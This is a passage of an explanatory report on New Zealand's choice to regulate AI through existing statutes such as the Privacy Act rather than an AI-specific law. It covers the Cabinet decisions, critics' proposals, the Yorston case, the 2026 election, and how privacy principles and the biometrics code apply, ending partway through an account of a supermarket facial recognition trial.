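# New Zealand's reliance on existing law instead of AI-specific regulation

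## Why the government chose not to write an AI law

New Zealand has no statute on artificial intelligence and no AI regulator. Its government relies on general laws about privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and other subjects, which apply to people who build or use AI as they do to everyone else. Ministers call this policy "light-touch" and say they will amend those laws when needed. *AI Regulation* (Massey and Ferrier, 2026), a comparison for the law firm Bell Gully, describes similar arrangements in Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada, while the European Union and China have detailed rules written for AI. The policy was still in place in early December 2026, although the November election had left the governing coalition one seat short of a majority.

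Four statutes matter most to people who build or use AI:

| Law | Subject | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act 2020 | Personal information | The Privacy Commissioner, an independent official, investigates; the Human Rights Review Tribunal decides claims |
| Fair Trading Act 1986 | Misleading conduct in trade | The Commerce Commission, through the courts; consumers and competitors can also sue |
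| Human Rights Act 1993 | Discrimination | The Human Rights Commission takes complaints and offers mediation; the Human Rights Review Tribunal decides claims |
| Copyright Act 1994 | Copying of creative works | Mainly copyright owners, who sue in the courts |

The Human Rights Review Tribunal works like a specialist court. It hears claims that an organisation has breached the Privacy Act or discriminated unlawfully, and it can award damages, including for humiliation and injury to feelings. A privacy claim normally reaches the Tribunal only after a complaint to the Privacy Commissioner.

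Most enforcement under these laws happens after an AI system is in use. A company must obey the Privacy Act from the day it starts using the system, but generally nobody checks the system beforehand, and an investigation starts once someone complains or a regulator notices a breach. By contrast, once the EU AI Act's provisions on high-risk systems apply, providers will have to meet detailed obligations before they put such a system on the market.

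### From a work programme to a strategy

The policy goes back to a Cabinet meeting on 24 July 2023, under the previous government, led by Labour. Ministers told the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) to work with other agencies on an AI programme and report back by early 2024, according to the minute, MBIE's *Additional Item* (2023). The programme was to cover the public sector, the wider economy and national security. Ministers did not decide whether it should lead to legislation.

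In June 2024, Judith Collins, the minister for science and technology and for digitising government in the National-led coalition, took a paper on AI to the Cabinet Economic Policy Committee. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) released it on 25 July as *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Collins proposed that ministers consider regulating only to "unlock innovation or address acute risks". If a proposal met that test, they should first use existing mechanisms, prefer quick options such as industry codes and technical standards, and borrow from other countries, and only then consider a standalone AI Act. Collins did not define "acute" or make anyone responsible for deciding when a risk had become acute.

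The committee agreed on 26 June, in slightly different terms. In the minute that MBIE published with the paper, ministers accept a "proportionate and risk-based approach" that uses existing mechanisms in preference to a standalone Act. The two-part test appears only in the argument for the decision. Because ministers agreed only to a preference, this government or a later one could still write an AI Act without reversing the decision.

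A year later, Shane Reti, who followed Collins in the science portfolio, argued in the next paper, MBIE's *Going for Growth* (2025), that businesses were best placed to decide how to use AI. He asked Cabinet to commit to rules "no more restrictive" than those of comparable countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Cabinet agreed on 30 June 2025, according to the minute from MBIE. Read literally, the commitment would permit a good deal of regulation, because Reti did not list the comparable countries, and the EU's AI Act applies to Denmark, Finland and Ireland, which are all small, advanced OECD economies.

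The strategy itself came out on 8 July 2025, and it added a legal argument. New Zealand has signed up to the OECD AI Principles, which date from 2019 and had 47 adherents, including the EU, when the OECD (2024) announced a revision. The Principles ask for five things:

- economic growth that is sustainable and widely shared
- respect for democracy and human rights, with privacy and fair treatment among them
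- openness about the use of AI, and explainability of its results
- systems that are safe, secure and reliable
- people or organisations who answer for how those systems work

The government says in MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that adopting these principles needs no "additional regulatory overlay beyond existing law". The principles serve as guidance on how to apply that law.

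This is correct about the Principles. They are soft law, meaning that the OECD reviews each adherent's progress and expects results but cannot enforce anything, and each country chooses its own means. The strategy offers very little evidence on whether New Zealand's statutes deliver the five principles. It mentions privacy, consumer protection and human rights law in general terms but does not match any principle to a statute. A reader can guess which statutes cover fairness and privacy, but it is much harder to guess which cover explainability, meaning that people can find out how a system reached its result.

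### The government's case

Collins's main argument was that New Zealand's laws are already principles-based and technology-neutral, meaning that they regulate conduct or outcomes, whatever tool a person uses. For example, the Fair Trading Act forbids misleading conduct in trade. If a shop's chatbot promises a five-year warranty on a product that has a one-year warranty, the shop could be liable, just as it could if a salesperson had made the promise. No court needs to decide whether the chatbot counts as AI. The Commerce Commission took the same position in guidance for businesses published in November 2026. Xinhua's *New Zealand regulator issues AI guidance for businesses* (2026) reports that its deputy chair, Anne Callinan, said businesses are responsible for outcomes whether people, algorithms or AI systems make the decisions. An AI Act, by contrast, would need a definition of AI, which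 could easily cover old software that raises no concern or miss new products.

AI is also a general-purpose technology. The ministry's examples include fraud detection, stock control, targeted advertising, driverless vehicles and the diagnosis of disease. Collins warned that rules for "predicted uses" or "speculated harms" could be too broad for many of these settings and could hurt productivity. Events abroad have since given this some support. Massey and Ferrier report that in June 2026 the EU postponed its deadline for standalone high-risk systems to December 2027 and its deadline for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. Colorado has replaced its broad 2024 law with a narrower one, and Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025. A country that had copied the EU's or Colorado's law in 2024 would probably be revising it now.

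The argument against an AI law is weaker for harms that have already happened, which require no speculation, and weaker still against a narrow rule for one use. Collins allowed for such rules by saying that existing frameworks could change to deal with AI harms. The Privacy Commissioner has since issued the Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025, which sets binding rules under the Privacy Act for the automated processing of faces, fingerprints, voices and similar data.

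Ministers also worry about uncertainty. A firm that expects a new law but does not know what it will require may put off buying or building an AI system. Reti responded by promising stable policy. A promise not to legislate reduces uncertainty about future law, but it does not help a firm that is unsure how existing law applies, such as what the Privacy Act requires of its chatbot. Some uncertainty about future law also remains, because the government has committed to amending laws "as and when needed".

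New Zealand's size is another reason. Building a foundation model, the large general system on which other AI products run, often costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which favours big economies. The strategy is therefore for New Zealand to adopt and adapt models built elsewhere, and Collins had earlier spoken of being a "fast follower" of international norms. Together, these points make a sensible case for leaving larger jurisdictions to regulate the developers of the most advanced models. California already imposes safety and transparency duties on them, and New Zealand has little leverage over companies based in San Francisco. New Zealand firms that sell AI products into Europe may have to meet the EU's rules anyway.

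But for a country that adopts AI developed elsewhere, most of the risks arise where people use it, such as in a bank's lending decisions or an employer's shortlisting. Rules for foreign developers leave much of that to local law. The small-country argument is therefore a good reason not to regulate frontier development, but a much weaker reason not to regulate use. A country that plans to follow others also needs a way to decide when to act. Collins suggested only that ministers could review progress in mid-2025. Australia, which also has no AI Act, offers an early case to consider. From 10 December 2026, organisations under its Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies certain automated decisions that may significantly affect people.

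### The evidence ministers had

Collins used several surveys to support the 2024 paper. In a 2023 Datacom survey of 200 senior business leaders, 49% had not yet adopted AI or had no plans to. A 2021 Qrious survey found that only 28% of businesses thought they understood AI's legal and ethical implications well. In a survey of small businesses by the accounting software company Xero, for which MBIE gives no date, 78% of New Zealand respondents were concerned that AI was outpacing regulation. In a 2023 Verian survey, over 66% of New Zealanders were extremely or very concerned that AI might be used maliciously, be unregulated and cause unintended harm.

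The last two figures could equally support a proposal for an AI Act. Collins treated the Verian result as evidence of mistrust that holds back a useful technology, and the Xero result as evidence of regulatory uncertainty. But a small business owner who thinks AI is outpacing regulation probably wants regulation to catch up. The Qrious figure could support either side, since clearer guidance and clearer statutes would both help a firm that does not understand its obligations. Only the Datacom figure is unrelated to law.

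It is not clear that law was the main barrier to adoption. Collins also cited a 2023 Westpac report that listed the barriers as skills, strategic vision, access to data and cost. By the time of the 2025 strategy, Datacom had found that 67% of larger businesses used AI, up from 48% a year earlier, and no change in the government's legal settings could easily explain the increase. Small firms were far behind, with 68% having no plans to evaluate or invest in AI. In Australia, only 38% of small and medium firms were not planning to adopt it. The two surveys may not be strictly comparable, but Australia had no AI Act either, so the lack of one cannot explain the gap.

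Both sides can quote the Privacy Commissioner's comment in paragraph 39 of the 2024 paper. He agreed that New Zealand did not yet need an AI-specific law, but thought the work programme would take too long. He said organisations were already making decisions about AI without clear guidance, and that this was driving public concern. He wanted quick progress on how existing laws apply to AI, because that would show whether they needed strengthening. The committee noted his concerns and recorded that agencies "may consider" the question. A year later he told Cabinet that he had still not seen an analysis of where existing rules worked well and where they left gaps, and he now wrote of "known regulatory gaps".

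Neither Cabinet paper came with a regulatory impact statement, which officials normally prepare when ministers propose a regulatory change. The statement sets out the problem and compares the costs and benefits of the options, including doing nothing. Collins's paper states that the proposal did not require one, and Reti's explains that this was because ministers were proposing no regulatory change. The omission followed the rules, but it meant that ministers twice chose existing law over an AI Act without formally comparing the two, or comparing either with targeted amendments to the Privacy Act.

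### Guidance and existing regulators

Without a new statute, the government carries out its policy mainly by publishing advice and by leaving regulators to use the powers they already have.

The main piece of advice is the ministry's Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses, which came out with the strategy. MBIE's *About this guidance* describes it as a voluntary resource that draws on the OECD Principles. It covers risks to cybersecurity, privacy, human rights, intellectual property and physical safety, among others, and businesses decide how relevant each part is to them. The guidance does not change their legal duties. MBIE's *Governance and accountability* lists the statutes that impose those duties, with a line on each. The line on the Fair Trading Act is that a business should avoid misleading or deceptive conduct in its use of AI tools or in their outputs. This is useful to an owner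 who had not realised that the Act applied, but one who wants to know how much checking of a chatbot is enough will need a lawyer.

Voluntary governance also lasts only as long as an organisation wants it to. In March 2026, for example, the ministry abandoned work on its own AI policy, according to official documents reported by Pennington (2026) in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended*. Staff had given feedback on the policy and raised concerns about governance, risk assessments and Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should control data about themselves. The ministry did not tell them it had dropped the work.

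Regulators with existing powers can do more, and the financial sector is the best example. On 15 October 2026 the Reserve Bank, which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Markets Authority, which polices financial conduct, set out what they expect of firms facing cyber risk from frontier AI. RBNZ and FMA (2026) warned of more cyber attacks, weak governance and oversight, and dependence on a few outside suppliers. They expect boards and senior managers to know where their business uses AI and who is accountable for it. The regulators presented these expectations as building on existing obligations. Since 2024, firms have had to report a material cyber incident within 72 hours (RBNZ, 2024).

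The two regulators could do this without a new law, and could respond to that year's models within the year. They could also act before anything went wrong, because they supervise financial firms continuously and can ask a bank about its controls at any time. Most of the economy has no comparable supervision. For example, no regulator routinely asks employers who screen job applicants with AI how the software works. The Human Rights Act applies to those employers in full, but enforcement will usually have to wait until a rejected applicant suspects discrimination and complains.

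## The case for changing the law

Critics of the government's policy disagree about how much should change. Some would keep general law as the foundation and amend it where they see specific gaps. Others want AI-specific rules, a public body to oversee AI, or both. Several of those who want a new body also want to amend existing statutes.

### Targeted reform

The largest project of targeted reform began in April 2026, when the Minister of Justice asked the Law Commission, an independent agency that advises on law reform, to review automated decision-making by government. The Law Commission (2026) said when it announced the project that New Zealand has no overarching law, standards or guidance on how agencies should automate decisions lawfully. Its president, Mark Hickford, said that agencies tend to work out the legal risks separately. Some may then adopt poor practices, while others avoid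 useful tools out of caution.

The Law Commission's terms of reference define automated decision-making broadly, covering both software that refuses a benefit by itself and software that scores cases, sorts them or makes recommendations for an official who then decides. The Commission will consider whether agencies need statutory authority to automate a decision, how administrative law, human rights law, the Privacy Act and the Official Information Act apply, and whether people need further safeguards. It may recommend legislation, guidance or both.

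The review will not examine AI regulation generally, for which the Commission refers readers to the government's 2025 strategy. It will also exclude decisions by private companies, such as a bank's scoring of borrowers. The Commission plans to consult the public in 2027 and report by mid-2028. The government of the day will then decide whether to act, so a new statute before 2029 seems unlikely.

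Ministers can fairly present the review as an example of their policy working, because they identified a legal problem and asked an expert body how to fix it. But agencies are not waiting for the review's findings. The government has already changed the law to allow automated decisions at the Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits. It also plans to cut 8,700 public service jobs, and the finance minister, Nicola Willis, hopes that AI will help make up for the cuts, according to The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* (2026).

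### The *Yorston* case

A recent case shows how unsettled the law on government software is. In November 2023 Allan Yorston asked the Ministry of Justice for a report of his criminal convictions, which the ministry's software compiles automatically from the courts' case management system. For each conviction, the report gave the date of sentencing as the date of conviction, although the courts had convicted him earlier. In one proceeding, the court convicted him on 19 March 2007 and sentenced him on 15 August 2007, but the report gave 15 August for both. The software had shown the correct conviction date until he was sentenced and then replaced it.

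Yorston believed that officials had falsified the record. Acting without a lawyer, he applied for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has used its power lawfully. In *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2025), Justice Radich of the High Court of New Zealand dismissed the claim, partly because the ministry had by then corrected the report by removing the column of conviction dates. Radich also held that the court had no jurisdiction, because filling in the report was "essentially mechanical" and involved no exercise of public power. The judge added that the position might be different if the ministry had delegated to software a decision that would otherwise be reviewable.

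Yorston appealed to the Court of Appeal of New Zealand. In *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), the Crown compared his case to one in which a court had held that the state accident insurer's routine destruction of old files was not reviewable. The judges disagreed. As the law firm Simpson Grierson explains in *Automation under review*, they considered that the ministry controls the system and is responsible for its accuracy, and that police and judges rely on it daily, including for sentencing. Producing the report was therefore an exercise of executive power, which courts must be able to review. It was harder to decide how far the review should go.

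The court still dismissed the appeal as moot, because the ministry had corrected the report and there was no useful order left to make. The judges' view on reviewability was not necessary to that result, so it is persuasive in later cases but does not bind other courts. Simpson Grierson concludes that the court left the point open. The Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), which refused Yorston a further appeal in July, describes the Court of Appeal more firmly as "finding" that the reports were reviewable. The Supreme Court did not examine that finding, since it also saw no live dispute. A High Court judge would probably follow the Court of Appeal now, but a future claimant cannot be sure.

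The software in this case was not AI and did not decide anything, but agencies will use a lot of AI in a similar way, to summarise a file or score a risk before an official acts. Even Radich did not rule out review where software makes the decision. It is unclear whether review extends to software that only supplies information for a decision, and the Law Commission has included such software in its own review.

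Yorston's experience also shows how much work it can take to get a remedy. He first tried a court registry and the Privacy Commissioner without getting the record corrected. The ministry identified the fault only after he sued, and the High Court held three hearings in 2024. He lost at every level but got a corrected report. Ministers could cite this as an example of existing law working, although few people would do this much to correct a wrong date.

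### Better guidance instead of new law

Agencies may need clearer instructions more than new statutes. Johniel Bocacao examined the laws that constrain government AI, including the Official Information Act, the Public Records Act and the Privacy Act, in a master's thesis at Victoria University of Wellington. *Unified Guidance Is All You Need* (Bocacao, 2026) argues that these laws are fit for purpose in principle, but that the guidance on applying them is fragmented, so agencies struggle to turn broad commitments into practice. Bocacao proposes a single New Zealand Artificial Intelligence Manual, modelled on the government's existing information security manual, with different advice for different techniques and uses.

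This argument supports the government's view of the statutes, though not its record in explaining them, and it applies only to the public sector. The Official Information Act lets people ask an agency about a decision it made, but it does not apply to private employers. A manual would mostly help agencies that already want to comply. Someone whom an agency has treated unlawfully would still need a legal right and a practical way to enforce it.

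### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes, which are fake images or videos showing a real person naked or in a sexual act, are the clearest example of a harm that existing law may not reach. In the Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation*, Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury, explains that the Crimes Act offence of making an intimate visual recording requires the victim to be in a place where they can reasonably expect privacy. A deepfake shows a scene that never happened, so there is no such place. The Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015 can deal with some abusive posts after they appear, but Mudgway considers it poorly suited to AI tools that create sexual images or spread abuse across hundreds of accounts.

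The recording offence applies whatever kind of camera is used, but it assumes that someone recorded a real event. This is a problem for the argument that technology-neutral law adapts by itself.

Laura McClure, an MP for ACT, one of the governing parties, has proposed the Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill. It would make non-consensual deepfake pornography a crime, as MinterEllison's *Labour unveils AI Action Plan* (2026) notes. The bill passed its first reading on 20 May 2026 and was still before a select committee in late October, according to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026). Parliament did not pass it before the election, and unfinished bills lapse unless the new Parliament votes to reinstate them.

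The bill fits the government's promise to amend existing law when needed, and Labour wants a ban too. But McClure introduced it as a member's bill, which comes from an individual MP and not from a minister, so it is weak evidence that the government itself has a reliable way to find and fill gaps in the law. A new offence may also leave some responsibility unclear. Mudgway asks whether the perpetrator of abuse produced by a chatbot is the user who typed the prompt or the platform that allowed the response.

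### The case for AI-specific rules

Andrew Lensen, a senior lecturer in AI at Victoria University of Wellington, wants New Zealand to regulate AI according to risk. In *New AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'*, he argues that businesses can ignore voluntary guidance. Modern AI models are also so complex that people may be unable to work out why one rejected a job applicant or a borrower. Systems that foreign companies trained on other populations could disadvantage Māori, and New Zealand may import them for use in health care or justice without oversight.

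Lensen proposes a version of the EU's system. The law would ban a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their daily behaviour. High-risk uses, such as hiring, would require a risk assessment and human oversight. Everything else, which is most AI, would face very few rules. Lensen does not want to copy the whole EU Act, which is more complex than New Zealand needs.

In October 2026, National's technology spokesperson, Penny Simmonds, defended the government's strategy as "proportionate to the risks that are there" and warned against regulating "hypothetical scenarios", News Wire reports. This is a fair reply to part of the argument, since Lensen's examples of people losing a job or a loan are warnings, not documented New Zealand cases. But applicants who do not know that software rejected them have no reason to complain, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that the harm is rare.

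In July 2025 Lensen praised the EU for resisting lobbying to delay its AI Act. But the EU has since postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which are the part New Zealand would most want to learn from.

On 1 September 2025, Lensen, Mudgway and Chris McGavin, who runs an AI consultancy with Lensen, published an open letter to Prime Minister Christopher Luxon and Labour leader Chris Hipkins. They asked both main parties to support "risk management-based AI regulation" and a national AI oversight body. More than 20 experts signed at first, and the number later passed 500, according to The Spinoff's *Politicians are happy to use AI. Are they willing to regulate it?*.

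The signatories disagree on what Parliament should pass. McGavin would accept either a standalone Act or a revision of existing laws. Ali Knott, a professor of AI at Victoria University of Wellington, told the Science Media Centre that New Zealand does not need a home-grown Act on how multinational companies develop AI. The government makes a similar argument about frontier developers, but Knott also wants a new oversight body to coordinate laws on how people use AI in New Zealand and represent the country in international talks.

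### Would clearer rules increase confidence?

Daimhin Warner, a privacy consultant and the New Zealand head of the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, makes a more commercial argument in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026). Warner starts from a remark by Singapore's data protection commissioner, Denise Wong, that "clarity in rules equals confidence in use". New Zealand organisations have a scattered set of mostly voluntary documents and must decide for themselves what good governance means, which Warner thinks makes them less likely to use AI confidently. Existing privacy law can deal with excessive collection, poor security and inaccurate information, but Warner thinks it does not adequately address opaque models, the inferences they draw, bias or accountability.

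The government's promise to update existing frameworks as needed, like Reti's promise of stable policy, leaves a business unsure what current law requires. Warner therefore has a better argument than MBIE's *Addressing barriers to AI uptake in New Zealand*, which says this "agile approach" gives businesses clarity.

It is less clear that New Zealand needs an AI Act. Lensen lists Singapore, Japan and New Zealand among the countries with the most relaxed approach to AI regulation. Warner admires Singapore's practical governance frameworks, testing methods and technical tools, all of which New Zealand could produce without a new statute. Larger businesses have also adopted AI quickly despite unclear rules, so the lack of clarity may affect how carefully firms use AI more than whether they use it.

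### What Labour and the Greens would create

Labour and the Greens both went into the 2026 election promising a new AI office. Labour published its plan on 9 September and the Greens followed on 12 October. An office that coordinates policy is not a regulator, which needs powers to investigate and to penalise or order changes. The proposals differ on this point:

| Proposal | New bodies | New rules |
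|---|---|---|
| Open letter (2025) | A national AI oversight body | Regulation based on risk, through an AI Act or existing statutes |
| Labour | An Office of AI to coordinate policy and develop standards; a separate online safety regulator | A ban on deepfake pornography; a copyright framework; data centre rules; a person accountable for government decisions about access to services |
| Greens | An AI office that would grow into an independent AI Commission | No fully automated public-service decisions with a substantive effect on people's lives; rights to challenge and opt out of AI-assisted decisions; public registers; labels on AI-generated content; audits of high-risk algorithms |

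Labour's *AI in New Zealand's Interests Action Plan* (2026) would put the Office of AI inside the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and fund it from existing resources. The office would set expectations for government procurement and identify emerging risks, among other tasks, but Labour gives it no power to investigate or fine companies. The regulator in the plan would oversee online safety, building on one the government already intends to create for its ban on social media for under-16s. The headline of RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026) is therefore easy to misread.

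Labour promises to review how privacy, consumer and employment protections apply to most other private uses of AI. This is closer to targeted reform than to an AI Act, even though Labour criticises National for relying "too much on existing law". The plan assigns someone to look for gaps, which the current policy does not clearly do. Labour's technology spokesperson, Reuben Davidson, could not say what the plan would cost.

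The Greens go further, proposing a right to opt out of AI-assisted decisions and an independent Commission. The right to opt out would probably need legislation, and it could be expensive because agencies would have to keep enough staff to decide cases without AI. The Commission could become a real regulator, depending on the powers Parliament gave it.

National wants to spread the work across departments rather than set up a separate AI office. David Seymour, the ACT leader and Minister for Regulation, told Labour that the Department of Internal Affairs already has an online safety regulator. But he also said somebody in government should monitor developments overseas and make sure New Zealand really is a "fast follower". A small office could do that, so the parties may be closer on this than they appear.

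### After the election

New Zealand voted on 7 November 2026. Preliminary results gave the coalition of National, ACT and New Zealand First a majority, but the final count on 27 November left it with 65 of 130 seats, one short. National won 40 seats and Labour 36, according to Reuters' *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026). The centrist Opportunity Party is the coalition's most likely partner, because its seats would give the coalition a majority but would not be enough for Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori to form one.

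Luxon had promised during the campaign not to work with Opportunity, but dropped that promise after the final count. He met its leader, Qiulae Wong, on 29 November for talks that his office called "constructive". In *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, Oliver (2026) thought a government was unlikely before the new year. Chapman (2026), in *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations*, reports that the two parties were still talking on 1 December and that the Greens had also become open to working with National. CNA's *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls just short of majority* (2026) reports that the country will have to vote again if Luxon cannot reach a deal.

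AI is unlikely to decide the negotiations. The Opportunity Party's five bottom lines concern prices, political reform, health, the oceans and the climate. A National-led government would probably keep the existing-law approach, perhaps adding the deepfake bill and someone to monitor rules abroad. The Law Commission's review should continue in any case, though the next government will decide what to do with the result.

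The choice between these positions depends on three questions about each statute. The first is whether it covers the harm. It is doubtful, for example, that the Crimes Act covers deepfakes. The second is whether a harmed person can find out what happened and prove it. Yorston could see the wrong dates on his own record, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software gave them a low score. The third is whether the likely penalty is large enough to make a company check its system before anyone complains.

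## What privacy law requires of AI users

The Privacy Act 2020 probably covers more uses of AI than any other New Zealand statute. It regulates what "agencies", which include businesses, public bodies and community groups of every size, do with information about identifiable people. The information does not have to be true. *Artificial intelligence and the Information Privacy Principles*, guidance published by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner in September 2023, counts fake social media profiles and deepfake images as personal information.

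The Privacy Act has exceptions for news reporting, the courts and individuals' domestic use of information, but the domestic exception does not cover conduct that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake at home may therefore breach the Act even if the Crimes Act offence does not apply. The victim could complain to the Privacy Commissioner and seek damages, but the breach would not be a crime.

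### How the privacy principles apply to AI

The Act's main rules are the information privacy principles (IPPs), which follow personal information from collection to deletion. They do not mention AI, but most of them matter to people who build or use it:

| Principle | What an agency must do | Where this matters for AI |
|---|---|---|
| IPP 1 | Collect only what it needs for a lawful purpose | Gathering training data; asking a chatbot about someone |
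| IPP 2 | Collect information from the person it is about, unless an exception applies | Training data from the internet; AI-generated claims about someone |
| IPP 3 | Tell people what it is collecting from them and why | Using customers' chat messages to train a model |
| IPP 3A | Tell people when it collects information about them from another source, unless an exception applies | Buying data, or generating it with AI |
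| IPP 4 | Collect by lawful and fair means | Collecting information in ways people do not expect, especially from children |
| IPP 5 | Keep information secure | Staff pasting files into an outside AI tool |
| IPPs 6 and 7 | Let people see their information and ask for corrections | Models that hold information nobody can find or change |
| IPP 8 | Take reasonable steps to check accuracy before using or disclosing information | Acting on an AI system's output |
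| IPP 9 | Keep information no longer than it needs to | Stored prompts and chat logs |
| IPPs 10 and 11 | Use and disclose information only for the purpose it was collected for, or a directly related one, unless an exception applies | Training a model on old customer records |

IPP 3A took effect on 1 May 2026 (Office of the Privacy Commissioner, *Quarterly Report of the Privacy Commissioner*, 2026). Before then, agencies had to notify people only when they collected information directly from them.

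The principles are hardest to apply to training data. Developers often take text and images from the internet, and the Act has an exception for publicly available information. The Commissioner warns against relying on it too readily, because scraped data may include social media profiles that are visible only after logging in. A business that buys a finished model usually cannot check whether the training data included such profiles. It also cannot easily correct information about someone in the model, since that information may be spread across the model with no practical way to find it. The guidance tells businesses to investigate the training process, but a small firm has little chance of getting answers from a large overseas developer. It can more easily control what its staff type into the tool and how they use the output.

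### A landlord and a chatbot

Suppose a landlord choosing a tenant pastes one applicant's name, application form and bank statements into a public chatbot and asks whether he would be reliable. The chatbot replies, falsely, that a previous landlord evicted him for unpaid rent. She believes it and rejects him.

Her clearest breach is of IPP 8, because she took no steps to check the claim before acting on it. A phone call to the previous landlord would probably have been enough. She cannot rely on how convincing the answer sounded, because the Commissioner's guidance warns that generative AI makes errors that sound confident.

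She may have breached other principles too. Under the Commissioner's guidance, asking an AI tool a question that generates information about a person counts as collecting that information, even if the answer is false. If so, she collected the eviction claim from a chatbot instead of from the applicant, which IPP 2 generally forbids. The exception for publicly available information is unlikely to apply, because nobody had published the claim. IPP 3A would also have required her to take reasonable steps to tell him she had collected it, unless an exception applied. But the Human Rights Review Tribunal does not have to follow the guidance and could interpret "collect" more narrowly.

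Whether she has disclosed the bank statements overseas depends on the chatbot's terms. If the provider only stores and processes them for her, she has not, although she remains responsible for protecting them. If the provider also uses them to train its next model, she probably has. Training a model is also unrelated to the applicant's reason for supplying the statements, which was to show that he could pay the rent.

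The Act covers this harm well without anyone having to define AI, but the applicant may struggle to find out that it happened. IPP 6 entitles him to ask for the information the landlord holds about him, including the chatbot's answer if she kept it, but he has little reason to ask if she says only that someone else got the flat. IPP 3A, which requires landlords to send privacy notices, should help, but a landlord who does not check a chatbot's answers may also fail to send them.

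### What the Commissioner expects

The Commissioner first set out expectations for generative AI in May 2023 and updated them on 15 June. The September guidance extended the advice to other AI tools. It says that organisations should:

- get senior leaders to approve the tool after considering its risks
- consider whether they need it and whether something else would do
- carry out a privacy impact assessment, a written study of the privacy risks, before using it
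- tell people how, when and why they use it
- engage with Māori about the risks to their information
- have procedures for accuracy and for people's access to their information
- have a person review the output before anyone acts on it
- make sure that the tool does not retain or disclose personal information

Some of these closely follow the principles, such as the points on accuracy and access. Others go beyond the principles, which do not require senior approval, a privacy impact assessment, human review or engagement with Māori. A company does not break the law just by skipping these measures, but it may find it harder to show that it took reasonable steps if something goes wrong.

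The guidance is also realistic about human review. People who oversee automated systems often miss errors, a problem the Commissioner's office calls "automation blindness", so reviewers need enough time and authority to disagree with the software. However, much of the document consists of questions for organisations to ask themselves. These are useful for planning, but organisations must decide whether their own answers are good enough.

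### Binding rules for biometrics

Section 32 of the Privacy Act also lets the Commissioner issue binding codes of practice that modify the privacy principles for a particular type of information or activity. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025) is secondary legislation, and breaching one of its rules is treated like breaching a privacy principle.

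The Code applies when a computer system analyses or compares information about someone's body or behaviour, such as their face, fingerprints, voice, walk or typing rhythm. It covers three activities:

- identification, such as comparing shoppers' faces with a watchlist
- verification, such as checking that a caller's voice matches the account holder's
- categorisation, such as inferring someone's mood, health or ethnicity

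The Code excludes systems that rely mainly on human analysis. It therefore covers software that recognises a shoplifter on a security camera, but not a guard who does the same job.

Rule 1 allows an organisation to collect biometric information only if it has a lawful purpose and the processing is effective in achieving that purpose. There must be no reasonably available alternative that would work as well with less privacy risk. The organisation must also have reasonable safeguards in place and believe, on reasonable grounds, that the processing is proportionate to its likely effects on people.

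To judge proportionality, the organisation weighs the benefit against the privacy risk and considers the cultural effects on Māori. A public benefit only has to outweigh the risk, but a private benefit to the organisation must outweigh it "to a substantial degree". A supermarket would therefore find it much easier to justify scanning faces to prevent assaults than to target advertising.

An organisation that cannot yet show that a biometric system is effective and necessary may run a trial for up to six months and extend it once by up to six more. It must still meet the tests on safeguards and proportionality during the trial. Under rule 3, organisations generally have to give people clear and conspicuous notice, before or when they collect biometric information, that they are collecting it, why, and whether there is an alternative. They must also tell people about any trial.

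Rule 10 of the Code sets the strictest limits. With some exceptions, an organisation may not use biometric information to infer someone's personality, emotions, intentions or mental state, or to sort people by characteristics that discrimination law protects, such as ethnicity or sexual orientation. It may estimate age. It may also infer health information if the person expressly agrees, and monitor tiredness or attention to reduce a safety risk, such as among truck drivers. Wider exceptions cover accessibility, serious threats to health or safety, and research with ethical approval. The Code does not count detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, as categorisation.

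Health agencies are exempt from the biometrics code when the information is health information, which a separate code covers. Intelligence agencies are exempt from several of the biometrics code's rules, including those on notice and categorisation. The biometrics code took effect on 3 November 2025 for new uses, while organisations already using biometrics had until 3 August 2026 to comply.

The Code is in effect technology-specific regulation, made without a new Act. It defines the technology it covers, sets conditions that organisations must meet before using it, and restricts particular uses. The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, while the Code's limits also apply in places such as shops, which makes it broader in that respect. Ministers can reasonably cite the Code as proof that existing law can adapt. But the Commissioner made special rules because he did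 not think the general principles were enough, which weakens the argument that technology-neutral law can deal with AI by itself.

The Code generally bars employers from using software to infer a job applicant's personality from their face or voice in a video interview, but only the general principles apply if the software infers it from the wording of their cover letter. The Commissioner could in principle write a similar code for automated decisions that use personal information, but a code cannot create new fines.

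### The Foodstuffs trial

The best evidence on how privacy law works for AI comes from a supermarket trial. Foodstuffs North Island, the cooperative behind the island's New World and Pak'nSave supermarkets, tested facial recognition in 25 stores from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* explains that the Commissioner had recommended a trial and monitored it. Because the Code did not yet exist, he judged the trial under the ordinary privacy principles.

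Cameras scanned every visitor's face, and software compared it with the store's watchlist of people who had behaved in seriously harmful ways. RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reports that stores could not share their watchlists or add anyone under 18 to them, that the system immediately deleted faces that did not match, and that two trained staff had to check each alert. During the trial, the company raised the required match score from 90% to 92.5% to reduce mistakes.

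The system made 225,972,004 scans, including repeat scans of the same people, and deleted 99.999% of these scans within a minute. It raised 1,742 alerts, or about one for every 130,000 scans. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the alerts (69%) as matches.

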